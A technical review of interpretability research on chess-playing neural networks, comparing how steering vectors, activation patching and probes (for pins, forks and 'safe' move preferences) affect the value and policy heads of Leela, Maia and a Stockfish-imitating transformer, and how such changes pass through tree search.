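A divergence of 0.1 is enough to shift an even choice between two moves to about 71% to 29%. In the network that imitates players rated 1500, the vectors raised the log-probability of the solution to new puzzles by 0.403 on average, which multiplies a typical probability by 1.5. With all three vectors active at once, the gain was 0.804, a factor of about 2.2. The networks for players rated 1100 and 1900 gave similar results.

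The vectors were less specific than their names suggest. With two or more vectors active, every tactic gained at least 1.5 times as much as from its own vector alone, so adding the fork vector to the pin vector helped with pins. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the push, so three identical vectors would together produce 0.9, and three vectors with unrelated effects would produce 0.3. Poupart and colleagues measured a combined divergence of 0.689. The vectors therefore probably share a large component, perhaps a general preference for forcing moves, although this approximation may be rough at that size. Poupart and colleagues warn that a change in behaviour does not by itself show what a vector means. Testing each vector on the other two kinds of puzzle, and on the same tactic carried out by a different piece, would help separate the concept from a general preference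 for forcing moves.

The gain also depended on where the vector was applied. With the same limit on the policy change, a vector in the first block of layers raised the score by 0.417, one in the last block by 0.152, and one in the policy head by 0.093. Vectors in the trunk can also change a value head's output, v, but those in the policy head cannot. The scores cover only the policy, so the vectors that helped most with pins and forks may also have had a sizeable effect on value that the study did not record.

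| Study | Network | Intervention | Policy result | Value result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues, 2023 | AlphaZero | Amplify a concept direction | Solve rate can rise, most with the best-fitting directions | None |
| Jenner and colleagues, 2024 | T82 | Copy activations from an altered position | Log odds of the correct move fall by 1.88 at an important square | Win log odds fall by 0.49 for L12H12 |
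| Cruz, 2025 | T82 | The same, by type of puzzle | Score of the correct move falls by up to 0.73 for one attention head | None |
| *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026 | BT4 | Strengthen, remove or copy a feature | Mating move goes from 28.8% to as little as 0.7% or as much as 90.6% | None, though two features follow v |
| Poupart and colleagues, 2026 | Maia | Add a vector for forks, pins or skewers | Log-probability of the solution rises by 0.403 | None |

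### Putting value and policy effects on one scale

A change of 0.06 in v and a change of 0.9 in a move's log odds have no common unit. Jenner and colleagues used log odds for both heads, which gives the numbers the same unit but does not make the heads equally sensitive. One head may respond strongly to almost any disturbance and would then seem to rely on every concept researchers tried.

Random directions can put value and policy effects on a common scale. Researchers push the same activations in the same positions by the same distance, but in random directions, and record how much each output typically changes. They then divide the concept's effect by that typical change. Suppose a concept push lowers the value v by 0.06 and a move's log odds by 0.9, while random pushes of equal length typically change them by 0.01 and 0.3. The scaled effects are 6 for value and 3 for policy. Relative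 to random pushes, the concept push affects value more than policy, even though its raw effect on the move's log odds is fifteen times larger than its raw effect on v.

The units cancel for a simple reason. For a small push of length α along a direction **d**, the change in v is α‖∇v‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between **d** and the gradient of v. Random directions in a space of n dimensions give changes with a typical size of α‖∇v‖/√n. Dividing one by the other leaves

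scaled value effect ≈ √n cos θ

The same derivation works for the log odds of a move, using the angle between the concept direction and the gradient of the log odds. Both scaled effects measure how closely the concept direction lines up with the output's gradient, and neither depends on the output's unit. The approximation fails for larger pushes, so researchers should report the result at several strengths.

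The Jensen–Shannon divergence changes when any of the move probabilities changes, while v is a single number, so a random intervention has many more ways to affect the divergence. The divergence should therefore be divided by its own random baseline, not by the baseline for a single move.

A random direction is also an imperfect control. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's activations occupied only about half the dimensions at the end of the trunk, so a large part of a random push may lie in dimensions where the activations of real positions never vary. A more realistic control would be the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen positions, scaled to the same length. The equivalent for activation patching is to copy activations from a position altered in an irrelevant way.

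Outside chess, Poupart and colleagues did compare against random directions. In a football simulation, one of the teams attempted 12.8 passes per match without intervention, 17.8 with a random vector and 64.0 with a vector built to encourage passing. The numbers varied widely between matches, but the gap between the two vectors is too large for disturbance alone to explain.

In that comparison they matched the random push by its effect on the policy, as they had scaled their vectors in chess. This is sensible for controlling behaviour but a poor way to compare the two heads, because it fixes the size of the policy effect in advance, so that size can't be a finding. It also fails for a direction that affects only the evaluation, since reaching the required policy divergence would take a very large push that moved the activations far outside their normal range. A milder version of this problem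 occurred in another of their tests, where the scaling became unstable because a fitted direction had almost no effect on the policy. Using pushes of equal length avoids this problem.

### Interventions chosen because they change the policy

Even a well-scaled comparison is unfair if the direction came from one of the two outputs. Poupart and colleagues built their vectors from the gradient of the solution's probability. Let **g** be the average of that gradient over the puzzles used to build the vector, and **u** the average gradient of v over the same puzzles. A small push along **g** then changes the two outputs on average by

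change in the solution's probability ≈ α **g** · **g** = α‖**g**‖²

change in v ≈ α **u** · **g**

The policy effect cannot be negative, and no other direction of the same length would produce a larger one on those puzzles. The value effect can be positive, negative or zero. The policy effect would probably be larger, but that would reflect how the vector was derived more than anything about forks or pins. Sandmann and colleagues also derived their directions from the policy, so those directions have the same bias.

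In a small grid-world experiment by Poupart and colleagues, the effect of an intervention depended strongly on how the vector was constructed. The agent could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route and took the upper one 43% of the time. A vector computed from the policy gradient raised this to 82%. The difference between the agent's average activations on the two routes gave 41%, and a random perturbation gave 45%.

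They attribute the failure to the agent's activations being identical in the square where the routes divide, whichever way it goes next. The activations differ only afterwards, so the difference reflects where the agent is, not what made it go there. A chess direction found by comparing positions with and without a pin could have the same limitation. Its construction favours neither the value head nor the policy head, but because it describes the position, a weak policy effect would not prove that pins are irrelevant to the choice of move.

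Studies can also select for an effect on one output without using a gradient. Jenner and colleagues accepted an altered position only if T82's probability for the winning move fell below 10%, and they rejected alterations that improved v by more than 0.1. The altered positions therefore had to have a large policy effect but did not need a value effect. In the BT4 study, features likewise counted as important if they influenced a move's probability, so a feature that changed only v would not have qualified.

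One remedy is to find the direction without using either output, for instance by training a probe on labelled positions, and then measure its effect on both. Another is to compute two directions from the same set of positions, one from the policy gradient and one from the value gradient, and measure the effect of each on both heads. For small pushes, each direction's effect on the other head should be the same fraction of the largest possible effect on that head, because this fraction equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With a cosine of 0.2, for example, the policy direction would change the value output a fifth as much as the value direction does, and vice versa. If the two measured fractions differed, the pushes would be too large for this linear approximation.

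## Does changing a pin representation change the move as well as the evaluation?

In one network, changing a representation of pins changed the predicted values much more often than the recommended move, according to *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. The network has no policy head, so the study compares the predicted values with the move chosen from them. The abstract gives the direction of each finding but no effect sizes, and it does not describe the test positions.

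### A network that scores one move at a time

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained the network to imitate Stockfish's scores for individual moves. They took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, and converted each score into a win percentage. This produced 15.3 billion training examples. The largest network has about 270 million weights in 16 layers.

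The network takes in 77 characters that describe the position and one token for a candidate move. It returns a probability for each of 128 buckets, which divide the range from 0% to 100% into equal steps of about 0.78 percentage points. The score of move a in position s is the average over the buckets:

Q(s, a) = Σ_i P(i | s, a) m_i

where m_i is the win percentage that bucket i stands for. Choosing a move takes one pass for every legal move, roughly 30 in a typical position, and the network plays the move with the highest score. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles in this way. In the same test, T82 solved 95.9% with its value head alone and 88.6% with its policy head alone.

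### Finding a direction for pins

An absolute pin is a pin against the king. If a knight is the only piece between its own king and an enemy rook on the same file, the knight cannot legally move, because that would leave the king in check. A rook pinned in the same place could still move along the file and capture the attacker. Whether a piece is pinned in this way follows from the rules, so a computer can label any number of positions without error.

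The network does not need to represent absolute pins to avoid illegal moves, because an outside program limits it to legal ones. When Ruoss and colleagues removed that limit, the network's top choice was legal on only 0.5% of test boards. Pins can still affect the values of legal moves. For instance, a pinned knight cannot recapture on a square it seems to defend.

A linear probe on the network's activations identified pins much better than three baselines did. One baseline was a linear probe on bitboards, which are lists of 64 ones and zeros that mark where each type of piece stands. This probe adds up a separate contribution from each square, so it cannot check in general that a king, a blocker and an attacker share a line with nothing else between them. It can only use indirect signs, such as how many bishops and rooks remain.

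Such a baseline can change how a probe's accuracy should be interpreted. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe for the disc colours in an Othello network reached 74.5% accuracy, but a probe on a plain record of where the discs had been placed reached 76.8%, so the network's activations added nothing. When each disc was labelled as the current player's or the opponent's, the network probe reached 98.6% and the baseline 80.8%, so the network's computation accounted for the gap.

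The other two baselines test different explanations for the pin probe's score. One is an untrained network with random weights, which also mixes information from different squares in a way that a probe might exploit. The other is a probe fitted to random labels. These labels contain nothing to learn, so a good score would mean that the probe was flexible enough to fit anything. The pin probe passed both tests, so the network seems to compute pins and store them in a form that a linear formula can extract.

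The researchers then patched activations along the pin direction, using a mean difference. In its usual form, this method compares the average activations of positions with and without the concept:

**d** = mean(**h** | pin) − mean(**h** | no pin)

It then steers the activations along **d**. Every absolute pin requires an enemy bishop, rook or queen, so **d** may also partly encode which pieces are left or how open the board is.

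### Bucket flips and move flips

Patching along the pin direction changed the value output but rarely changed the recommended move. The researchers counted bucket flips, which presumably means changes in the most probable bucket, and scored each legal move individually to find which one the network would recommend after patching. The bucket-flip rate was much higher than the rate of move changes.

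A very small change can cause a bucket flip. Under the formula Ruoss and colleagues give for converting Stockfish's scores into win percentages, one bucket is worth about a twelfth of a pawn near an even position. Training also spreads each target over neighbouring buckets. If a value lies exactly on the boundary between two buckets, each gets about 41% of the target, so a tiny change can decide which one the network rates higher.

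Whether the move changes depends instead on the gap between the two best moves. The next table gives two invented positions in which, for simplicity, the most probable bucket is the one that contains the move's score.

| Position | Move | Score before | Score after | Bucket before | Bucket after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 62.0% | 59.5% | 80 | 77 |
| 1 | B | 57.0% | 54.8% | 73 | 71 |
| 2 | C | 62.4% | 62.0% | 80 | 80 |
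| 2 | D | 62.1% | 62.3% | 80 | 80 |

In position 1, the evaluation buckets of both moves change, but A remains the better move because most of the fall in evaluation is common to both moves. In position 2, neither move's bucket changes, but D replaces C as the better move.

Won positions can resemble position 2. The top bucket covers every forced mate and every advantage above about 13 pawns, so several winning moves may fall in it. Ruoss and colleagues show a game in which a smaller, 9-million-weight version of the network could force mate in three moves but chose a mate in five, because both were in the top bucket. An intervention could easily change the choice between two such moves without a bucket flip.

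The most probable bucket can also change greatly when the score barely does. Suppose the network gives a risky sacrifice a 51% probability of landing in a bucket near 95% and a 49% probability of landing in one near 10%. If a push reverses the two probabilities, the most probable bucket changes from a likely win to a likely loss, but the score falls only from about 53% to 52%. A change in the most probable bucket therefore doesn't reliably show how much even one move's value has changed.

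### The placebo direction

As a placebo, the researchers also patched along a direction for a broader concept, the geometric alignment of a king with a sliding piece (a bishop, rook or queen). Every absolute pin involves such an alignment, but an alignment need not be a pin. For example, there may be two pieces between the king and the slider, or none, in which case the king is in check. The placebo direction was nearly orthogonal to the pin direction, and pushes of equal size had a larger effect along it than along the pin direction.

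The pin and alignment directions are nearly orthogonal, so the placebo push along the alignment direction contains almost none of the pin push, and its effect cannot come from adding pins that way. Both pushes can still affect the output. Suppose the gradient of the output has a cosine of 0.3 with the pin direction and 0.4 with the alignment direction. If the patch changes a vector of 1,024 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with the gradient. The pin push would then have nearly 10 times the effect of a random push, and the placebo nearly 13 times. A researcher who compared the pin direction only with random ones would conclude that the network responds specially to pins, even though the placebo has a larger effect.

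The placebo result removes the support for that conclusion, but the network may still use pins. King–slider alignment matters in chess even without a pin, because it creates checks and discovered attacks, so a network that uses alignment and pins separately could produce the same result. Any direction taken from real positions might also change the output more than a random one. A control direction for a feature with little bearing on the game's outcome would help distinguish these explanations.

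Researchers had a similar problem with a single attention head in Maia-3, the newest network in the Maia family. Their earlier causal evidence suggested that the head detected knight forks. *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* reports that tests on purpose-built positions contradicted this and showed that the head mostly suppresses pointless knight moves. The earlier evidence had pointed to forks because they are one kind of knight move that the head does not suppress.

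### Readable in one layer, influential in another

In both the 270M network and the 8-layer 9M version, the probe identified pins best at a different layer from the one where patching had the largest effect. The abstract does not state which layer is earlier.

The layer where a pin is most readable can come before or after the layer where patching has the most effect. A network may compute a pin several layers before using it, or it may keep a readable trace of the pin after the layers that use it. The size of the push can also shift the patching peak, because a push of fixed length is relatively weak in layers with larger activations.

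Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed the 270M network for six other strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. Probe accuracy fell from roughly 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. They interpret this decline as a drift away from human concepts. But they did not intervene on the activations, so the decline does not show that the output depends less on these concepts in later layers.

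### Why the recommended move rarely changed

One explanation is that the network does not use the pin direction to compare moves, perhaps because the direction carries too little detail. If the probe's label records only whether a position contains a pin, pushing along the direction adds "there is a pin" without specifying which piece is pinned. Choosing a move requires that detail, because a pinned knight and a pinned bishop call for different moves. Without it, the push could mostly shift all moves together.

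Another explanation is that few of the test positions involved a close decision that depended on a pin. The network might then take pins fully into account and still select the same move, because the best move was too far ahead of the alternatives. Many positions also contain a pin that is irrelevant to the best move.

Patching along linear directions can change a network's choice. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that patching a Sudoku network with probe vectors changed its top prediction in 95% to 99.7% of runs, depending on the layer. These patches were strong, lowering the original answer's score by more than 13 in most layers, from an average of 16.8. Sudoku also differs from chess in that the state of the grid directly determines which digits are allowed, whereas a pin is usually one consideration among many.

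The 270M network's games also give some evidence that it takes account of pins. Ruoss and colleagues asked chess masters to review its games, and the masters noted one in which it sacrificed a pawn for long-term pressure based on a pin along the back rank. This is a human interpretation of one game, and even if it is right, the network might represent the pin somewhere other than along the patched direction.

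The abstract does not settle the question, but the scores of individual moves could. Subtracting the average change in score from each move's change gives that move's relative shift. If these shifts are no larger than those caused by pushes in random directions, the pin direction probably plays little part in comparing moves. If they are larger, and the scores of moves that break or exploit a pin shift as expected, wide gaps between the moves' scores would explain why the chosen move rarely changes. A sharper test would use only positions where the two best moves score within a point or two of each other and just one of them deals with the pin.

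### From one output to two heads

The split between value and move in the pin study must come from how a change in value is distributed over the moves. It cannot come from separate heads, because both measurements use the same output. The same split can occur in Leela or AlphaZero when a player chooses moves with the value head alone.

Move flips may not be rare even for such a player. In the network of Ruoss and colleagues, the candidate move is part of the input, so the patched activations already contain information about the move. A value head evaluates the position after the move, when it is the opponent's turn and the pin may be gone. The network of Ruoss and colleagues was also trained on Stockfish's win percentages, while the value head was trained mostly on the results of self-play games.

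The pin study provides no basis for predicting how a push would affect a policy head, which has its own weights and training target. A push that leaves the ranking of moves by value unchanged could change the policy's top move often or not at all.

Leela's transformers keep a separate vector for every square, so researchers could run a more precise experiment by adding the pin direction only at one piece's square. Adding it at a knight's square at the end of the trunk would directly affect the policy scores of the knight's moves and of captures of the knight. Adding it in an earlier layer would also let attention carry the information to other pieces that could attack the knight.

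Ruoss and colleagues also trained three networks that could be used to isolate the effect of the training target. Each has 9 million weights and was trained on 40 million examples. One predicts the value of a move, another predicts the value of a position, and the third is a policy network that predicts Stockfish's best move. In a tournament, the two value networks finished about 250 Elo above the policy network. Finding a pin direction in each network by the same method and patching along it in the same positions would show whether training on values or on moves makes the chosen move more sensitive to a pin.

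## What happens when the policy rejects a move that the value head prefers?

T82 has two heads that can disagree, whereas the pin study had a single output. In thousands of puzzles, T82's policy head ranks another move above the winning one, even though its value head rates the position after the winning move higher.

Sandmann and colleagues found that in many such puzzles the winning move leads at an earlier layer and then loses the lead. They call these forgotten puzzles. They attribute the loss to "safety priors", learned general preferences for safe moves. (This is a different use of "prior" from the move probability that guides a search.)

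### Reading a move preference from an earlier layer

The logit lens, a technique from research on language models, applies the policy head to an earlier layer's activations instead of the final layer's, to find which move would rank first if the computation stopped there. T82 rescales its activations after every attention and feed-forward step, so the activations at layer 10 are not in the form the policy head normally receives. Sandmann and colleagues therefore pass them through the remaining layers with the attention and feed-forward outputs set to zero, so that those layers rescale the activations without adding anything to them.

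The method also leaves out the constants that the later rescaling steps would add. Including these constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and barely changes which puzzles are forgotten.

T82's layers run from 0 to 14. In a tournament between the policies read from each layer, layer 0 had an Elo rating of 609, layer 10 had 1082, layer 13 had 1670 and the full network had 2268. The readings therefore contain chess knowledge, but the top move at layer 10 comes from a much weaker policy than the full network's.

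To collect forgotten puzzles, the researchers started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They excluded mates in one and kept puzzles with a solution at least three moves long, counting the opponent's reply, in which a weaker network gave the correct first move a probability below 5% and the reply a probability above 70%. A puzzle counted as forgotten if the correct first move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final policy. T82 also had to give more than 50% to each of the player's later moves, so it can finish the combination once the first move has been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that T82's policy solves. Several other Leela networks of different sizes and ages also have forgotten puzzles.

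### Did the earlier layers work out the solution?

The condition that the correct move leads at any earlier layer is lenient, because an early layer can rank it first by accident. In one forgotten puzzle, the winning queen sacrifice already has a probability of 45.7% at layer 0, where the network has done almost no computation. The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so a crude bias towards captures would often rank the correct move first.

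To test whether calculation played a part, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles. They replaced the activations at the square where the player's second move lands with activations from an altered position. They then compared how much this reduced the network's preference for the correct first move with the effect of the same change at a random square. By this test, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 usable puzzles.

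They then cut the one connection in attention head L12H12 that carries information from that square to the landing square of the first move, and read the policy at layer 13. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at that layer. Cutting the connection displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections did so in 9.8%. When they also cut the matching connection in head L13H3, the 29.9% rose to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, since the information may travel by other routes.

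How much Leela calculates in general is disputed. The LessWrong post *evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural* rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of its strength at puzzles. A reply in the discussion argues that a correct answer to a puzzle in the look-ahead dataset is evidence that Leela noticed a non-obvious tactic, because a much weaker network had failed those puzzles. The forgotten puzzles passed a similar filter. But Cruz found that Leela's look-ahead varies greatly from position to position, so the forgotten set probably includes both solutions that the network worked out and moves that it ranked first for cruder reasons.

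In 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles (44%), the correct move still leads at layer 13 and loses its lead in the final layer. In the others, it loses the lead earlier. Among the 23,601 solved puzzles, the correct move already leads at layer 13 in 76.7%, so the final layer corrects about 5,500 puzzles, more than the 3,781 it turns from right to wrong.

### The value head before and after the correct move

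In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's move. However, its estimate for the puzzle position itself is pessimistic. The table gives averages from the viewpoint of the player to move. The last two rows average the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
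|---|---|---|
| Win probability at the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw probability at the puzzle position | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss probability at the puzzle position | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Evaluation (v) at the puzzle position | −0.15 | 0.48 |
| Win probability after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Win probability, averaged over the policy's moves | 23.0% | 70.4% |
| Loss probability, averaged over the policy's moves | 41.1% | 16.0% |

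The value head can prefer the correct move and still give the puzzle position a low evaluation because it is evaluating two different positions. After the correct move, the sacrifice has been played, and the value head only has to evaluate the result. Before the move, a high evaluation would require the network to detect that the sacrifice is available and that it works. The policy and value heads therefore do not contradict each other about the puzzle position, where both mostly miss the win.

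Sandmann and colleagues relate the two positions through the averaging rule for imperfect players. On forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and the win probability after that move is about 75.7%. This contributes 12.8 percentage points to the 23.0% in the table. Moves that Stockfish evaluates as drawn receive 28.3% of the policy's probability and add 4.3 points, because the value head still assigns them some chance of winning. Losing moves receive 27.0% and add only 0.9 points.

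The direct estimate of 21.6% is thus about right for a player who finds the winning move one time in six. If the policy always chose the winning move, the average would be 75.6%. The match is less close for draws, where the value head's probability at the puzzle position is 6.2 percentage points higher than the average over the moves.

This account is incomplete because the value head learned from games played with search, not from games in which the raw policy chose the moves. In forgotten puzzles, a self-play search gives the correct move about 93% of its visits. The player would usually find the win, so an accurate value head should put the winning chances at roughly 70% or more. Its estimate matches the raw policy instead, probably because the value and policy heads read the same final activations, in which the winning move has already lost much of its support. Sandmann and colleagues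 add that these positions most likely never occurred in training, so training had little chance to correct the estimate.

The 97.0% needs careful interpretation too. It is based on comparing the correct move with the policy's top move, not with every legal move, and small preferences count as much as large ones. The filters may also have raised it, because a puzzle entered the set only if T82 could find the rest of the solution, and a network that can continue a combination is likely to evaluate it well.

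### A rook sacrifice that drops from 88% to 12%

In Lichess puzzle DsaGi, Black wins with the rook capture Rxg4+. White's king takes the rook, but Black comes out ahead in material. Rxg4+ is the top-ranked move from layer 4 to layer 13, never falling below 61%, but it ranks third in the final policy.

| Move | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Final policy | Value head after the move (win / draw / loss) | Stockfish, in pawns |
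|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rxg4+ | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% | 97.9% / 1.9% / 0.2% | +6.10 |
| Rf1+ | 2.0% | 16.9% | 40.4% | 0.8% / 25.6% / 73.6% | −0.05 |
| Rh1 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 23.0% | 0.9% / 35.8% / 63.3% | −0.15 |

The value head gives Black a 97.9% chance of winning after the capture on g4 and 0.8% after Rf1+, the policy's choice. A player that used the value head to evaluate the position after each of the 23 legal moves would capture on g4. But the value head gives Black only a 4.5% chance of winning and a 72.4% chance of losing in the puzzle position, an evaluation of −0.68.

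The published figures for all 23 moves can be used to check the averaging rule in this position. Weighted by the final policy, the moves average −0.55, or −0.76 without the capture. The direct evaluation is −0.68, which matches the average if the capture were played about 5% of the time instead of 12%. The value head therefore gives the sacrifice even less weight than the policy head does here, though this is one position and the rule is only approximate in single cases.

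The value head is also wrong about the alternatives. Stockfish evaluates the positions after Rf1+ and Rh1 as about equal, while the value head scores both as probable losses for Black. It ranks the winning move correctly but scores the alternatives too low. By Stockfish's evaluation, the policy gives up a won position for a level one, whereas the value head's estimate drops from a near-certain win to a probable loss.

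### Steering the policy away from safe moves

To test whether a preference for safe moves costs T82 these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues first measured how each layer's policy favours a concept. They scored positions with Stockfish 8's evaluation terms and computed the average change that the policy's moves would bring:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m at layer ℓ, and c(s) and c(s_m) are the concept's scores before and after the move. Suppose a policy gives 70% probability to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 30% to one that worsens it by 10. The concept preference is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 hundredths of a pawn.

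On 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that make threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The steering formula is

**h′** = **h** + α E[‖**h**‖] **g** / ‖**g**‖, with **g** = E[∇Δc_L]

where Δc_L is the final policy's concept preference, **g** is its gradient averaged over the engine-game positions and all 64 squares, and E[‖**h**‖] is the typical length of a square's activation vector at that layer. The formula adds the same 768 numbers to every square.

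The vector **g** describes how to make the final policy favour moves that change the king-safety and threat scores. It does not represent "my king is safe" or "my opponent has threats", so the experiment tests move preferences and does not show how T82 represents king safety in a given position.

The best setting steered the network after layer 13 to weaken its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers chose the steering strength on a random half of 10,000 general puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. The average solve rate was 92.4%, compared with 88.6% without steering. With the strength fixed at α = −0.5, T82 solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved without steering.

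The researchers then removed 53 forgotten puzzles that were also among the general ones and applied this setting to the remaining 8,595. Steering recovered 71.7% of them. They had taken the push from engine games and its strength from the general puzzles, so neither was fitted to the forgotten puzzles.

As a control, the researchers steered along 50 random directions, choosing the strength for each in the same way. Three of the four safety-related concepts (the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king) did much better than the random average at every layer and reached solve rates of 91.8% to 92.4% at their best layers. The fourth, the player's own king safety, helped only in the last layers and reached at most 90.9%. When the procedure selected from all concepts and layers as well as strengths, it selected a safety-related concept in all 200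 repetitions.

### The value effect of steering is unknown

These results show that steering affects the policy. Sandmann and colleagues report solve rates under steering and, for one setting, track the correct move's probability through the layers. They do not report the value head's output, so it is unknown whether steering also changes the evaluation.

The push is large and happens in the trunk, so v would very probably change. The direction is hard to predict because the gradient came from the policy.

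If the low value estimate at the puzzle position has the same cause as the policy's mistake, steering should raise v from −0.15 as the policy comes to prefer the correct move. If v stays near −0.15 while the policy switches to the winning move, the intervention has changed the choice of move without changing the network's estimate of the result. The researchers would also have to re-evaluate the positions after the moves under steering, since steering that weakens attention to the opponent's threats might make those evaluations worse.

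### Does a preference for safe moves cause the mistakes?

Sandmann and colleagues call steering causal evidence that safety priors override solutions the network has already computed. Steering clearly shows that a push towards aggressive moves is enough to recover most forgotten puzzles. It is harder to establish that a preference for safe moves removed the solutions in the first place. Nearly all the answers are aggressive moves, so any push towards such moves should increase the number of puzzles solved, whatever caused the mistakes.

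Among the general puzzles, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but it also solved 34.4% of those that T82 had not solved at any layer, where there was no leading solution to restore. Given the total of 519 gains, these percentages imply that about 280 were forgotten puzzles and 240 were puzzles T82 had never solved. Nearly half the improvement therefore came from puzzles that the override account does not cover. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles fits the account, but it would also arise if their correct moves were already closer to being the top choice and needed less steering.

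The researchers tested a related objection, that the safety concepts merely mark captures, checks and sacrifices. They measured how well each of 31 concepts separated these types of move from the other candidates. Concepts that separated them better also tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But the three concepts that worked at every layer did better than this relation predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other concepts. The type of move therefore explains part of the effect, and something more specific to threats and exposed kings seems to add to it. Own king safety, the concept closest to the ordinary meaning of "safe play", was only slightly above the prediction.

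Steering at an early layer provides better evidence for an override. Steering layer 2 towards moves that expose the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1% and recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the probability of the correct move stayed close to its usual course through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds appeared in the final layer. The steering therefore seems to have weakened whatever the final layer does to suppress the correct move, because the gain should have appeared earlier if steering had helped the network find better solutions.

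"Safe" here describes moves that usually keep the king protected and the material intact, not moves that are less risky in the positions at hand. T82's policy replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of forgotten puzzles. In DsaGi, the value head predicts a loss after the supposedly safe Rf1+, which is itself a check. A player willing to accept fewer wins for fewer losses would have captured on g4, where the loss probability is 0.2%. The policy seems instead to favour a kind of move that works well in ordinary positions but fails in these. This fits the high average share of search visits that goes to the correct move, since the training target would then have favoured the solution.

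Sandmann and colleagues state three main limits. They do not explain how the final layers apply the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal experiments only on T82. Stockfish's terms are stand-ins that score a position one move ahead, so the network may be using features that match none of them. They also relied on their own intuition about which terms relate to cautious play when choosing which to call safety-related.

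## How does a changed evaluation or move preference pass through the tree search?

In forgotten puzzles, T82's policy head ranks the wrong move first, while its value head nearly always rates the right one higher. In a game, the search combines the two outputs, so an intervention can change which move is played through either the priors or the averaged evaluations. Which route matters more depends on the search budget and on where in the tree researchers intervene.

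### One iteration of the search

At each position s, the search follows the move a with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average evaluation found so far below the move, from the viewpoint of the player who makes it. P(s,a) is the move's prior, N(s,a) is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The constant c sets the weight of the prior. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) gives AlphaZero's value of c as 2.5 and says Leela had long used 3.4. Sandmann and colleagues list 1.745 for T82 in normal play.

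Suppose c is 2 and White has two moves, A and B, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. The search has visited A seven times, with an average value of 0.20, and B three times, with an average of 0.30. A scores 0.20 + 2 × 0.7 × √10 / 8 = 0.75, and B scores 0.30 + 2 × 0.3 × √10 / 4 = 0.77, so the search follows B. It applies the same rule to Black's replies, using averages from Black's viewpoint, and continues until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The policy head then supplies priors for the moves in that position, and the value head supplies v.

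If the new position comes after one reply by Black, White is to move again. With v = 0.10, B's average becomes (3 × 0.30 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.25, and the search records −0.10 for Black's reply. B's score drops to 0.65 while A's rises to 0.78, so the next iteration follows A.

The search scores checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule exactly, without the network, so an intervention on the network doesn't change those scores. It can affect the provisional value that the search gives a move without visits, which has no average yet. In Leela Chess Zero, according to its *Alphazero Primer*, this provisional value is the average value of the position the move starts from, minus an amount that depends on the total prior of the moves already visited.

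### From scores to visit counts

Each visit to a move lowers its score and raises the scores of the others, so the scores stay close together as the search goes on. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, use this to derive the visit counts. Drop the 1 in the denominator, which matters little after many visits, and assume that every move has reached the same score α:

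Q(a) + c P(a) √N / N(a) = α

Solving for the visits gives

N(a) = c √N P(a) / (α − Q(a))

The visits must add up to N, and this determines α:

Σ_a P(a) / (α − Q(a)) = √N / c

The left-hand side falls from infinity towards zero as α rises from the highest Q upwards, so exactly one α fits.

Adding the same amount to every move's Q raises α by that amount and doesn't change the visit counts. If all the moves have equal values, the visits are proportional to the priors at any search budget.

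Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, reached the same formula from another direction. They showed that the visit shares y(a) = N(a)/N approximate the solution of an optimization problem, which is to maximize

Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P, y), where λ is about c/√N

The first term is larger when more visits go to moves with high values. The second term penalizes differences between the distribution of visits and the priors. A value intervention changes the first term, and a policy intervention changes the second. Since λ shrinks as visits accumulate, the penalty weakens and the values have more influence on which moves are visited.

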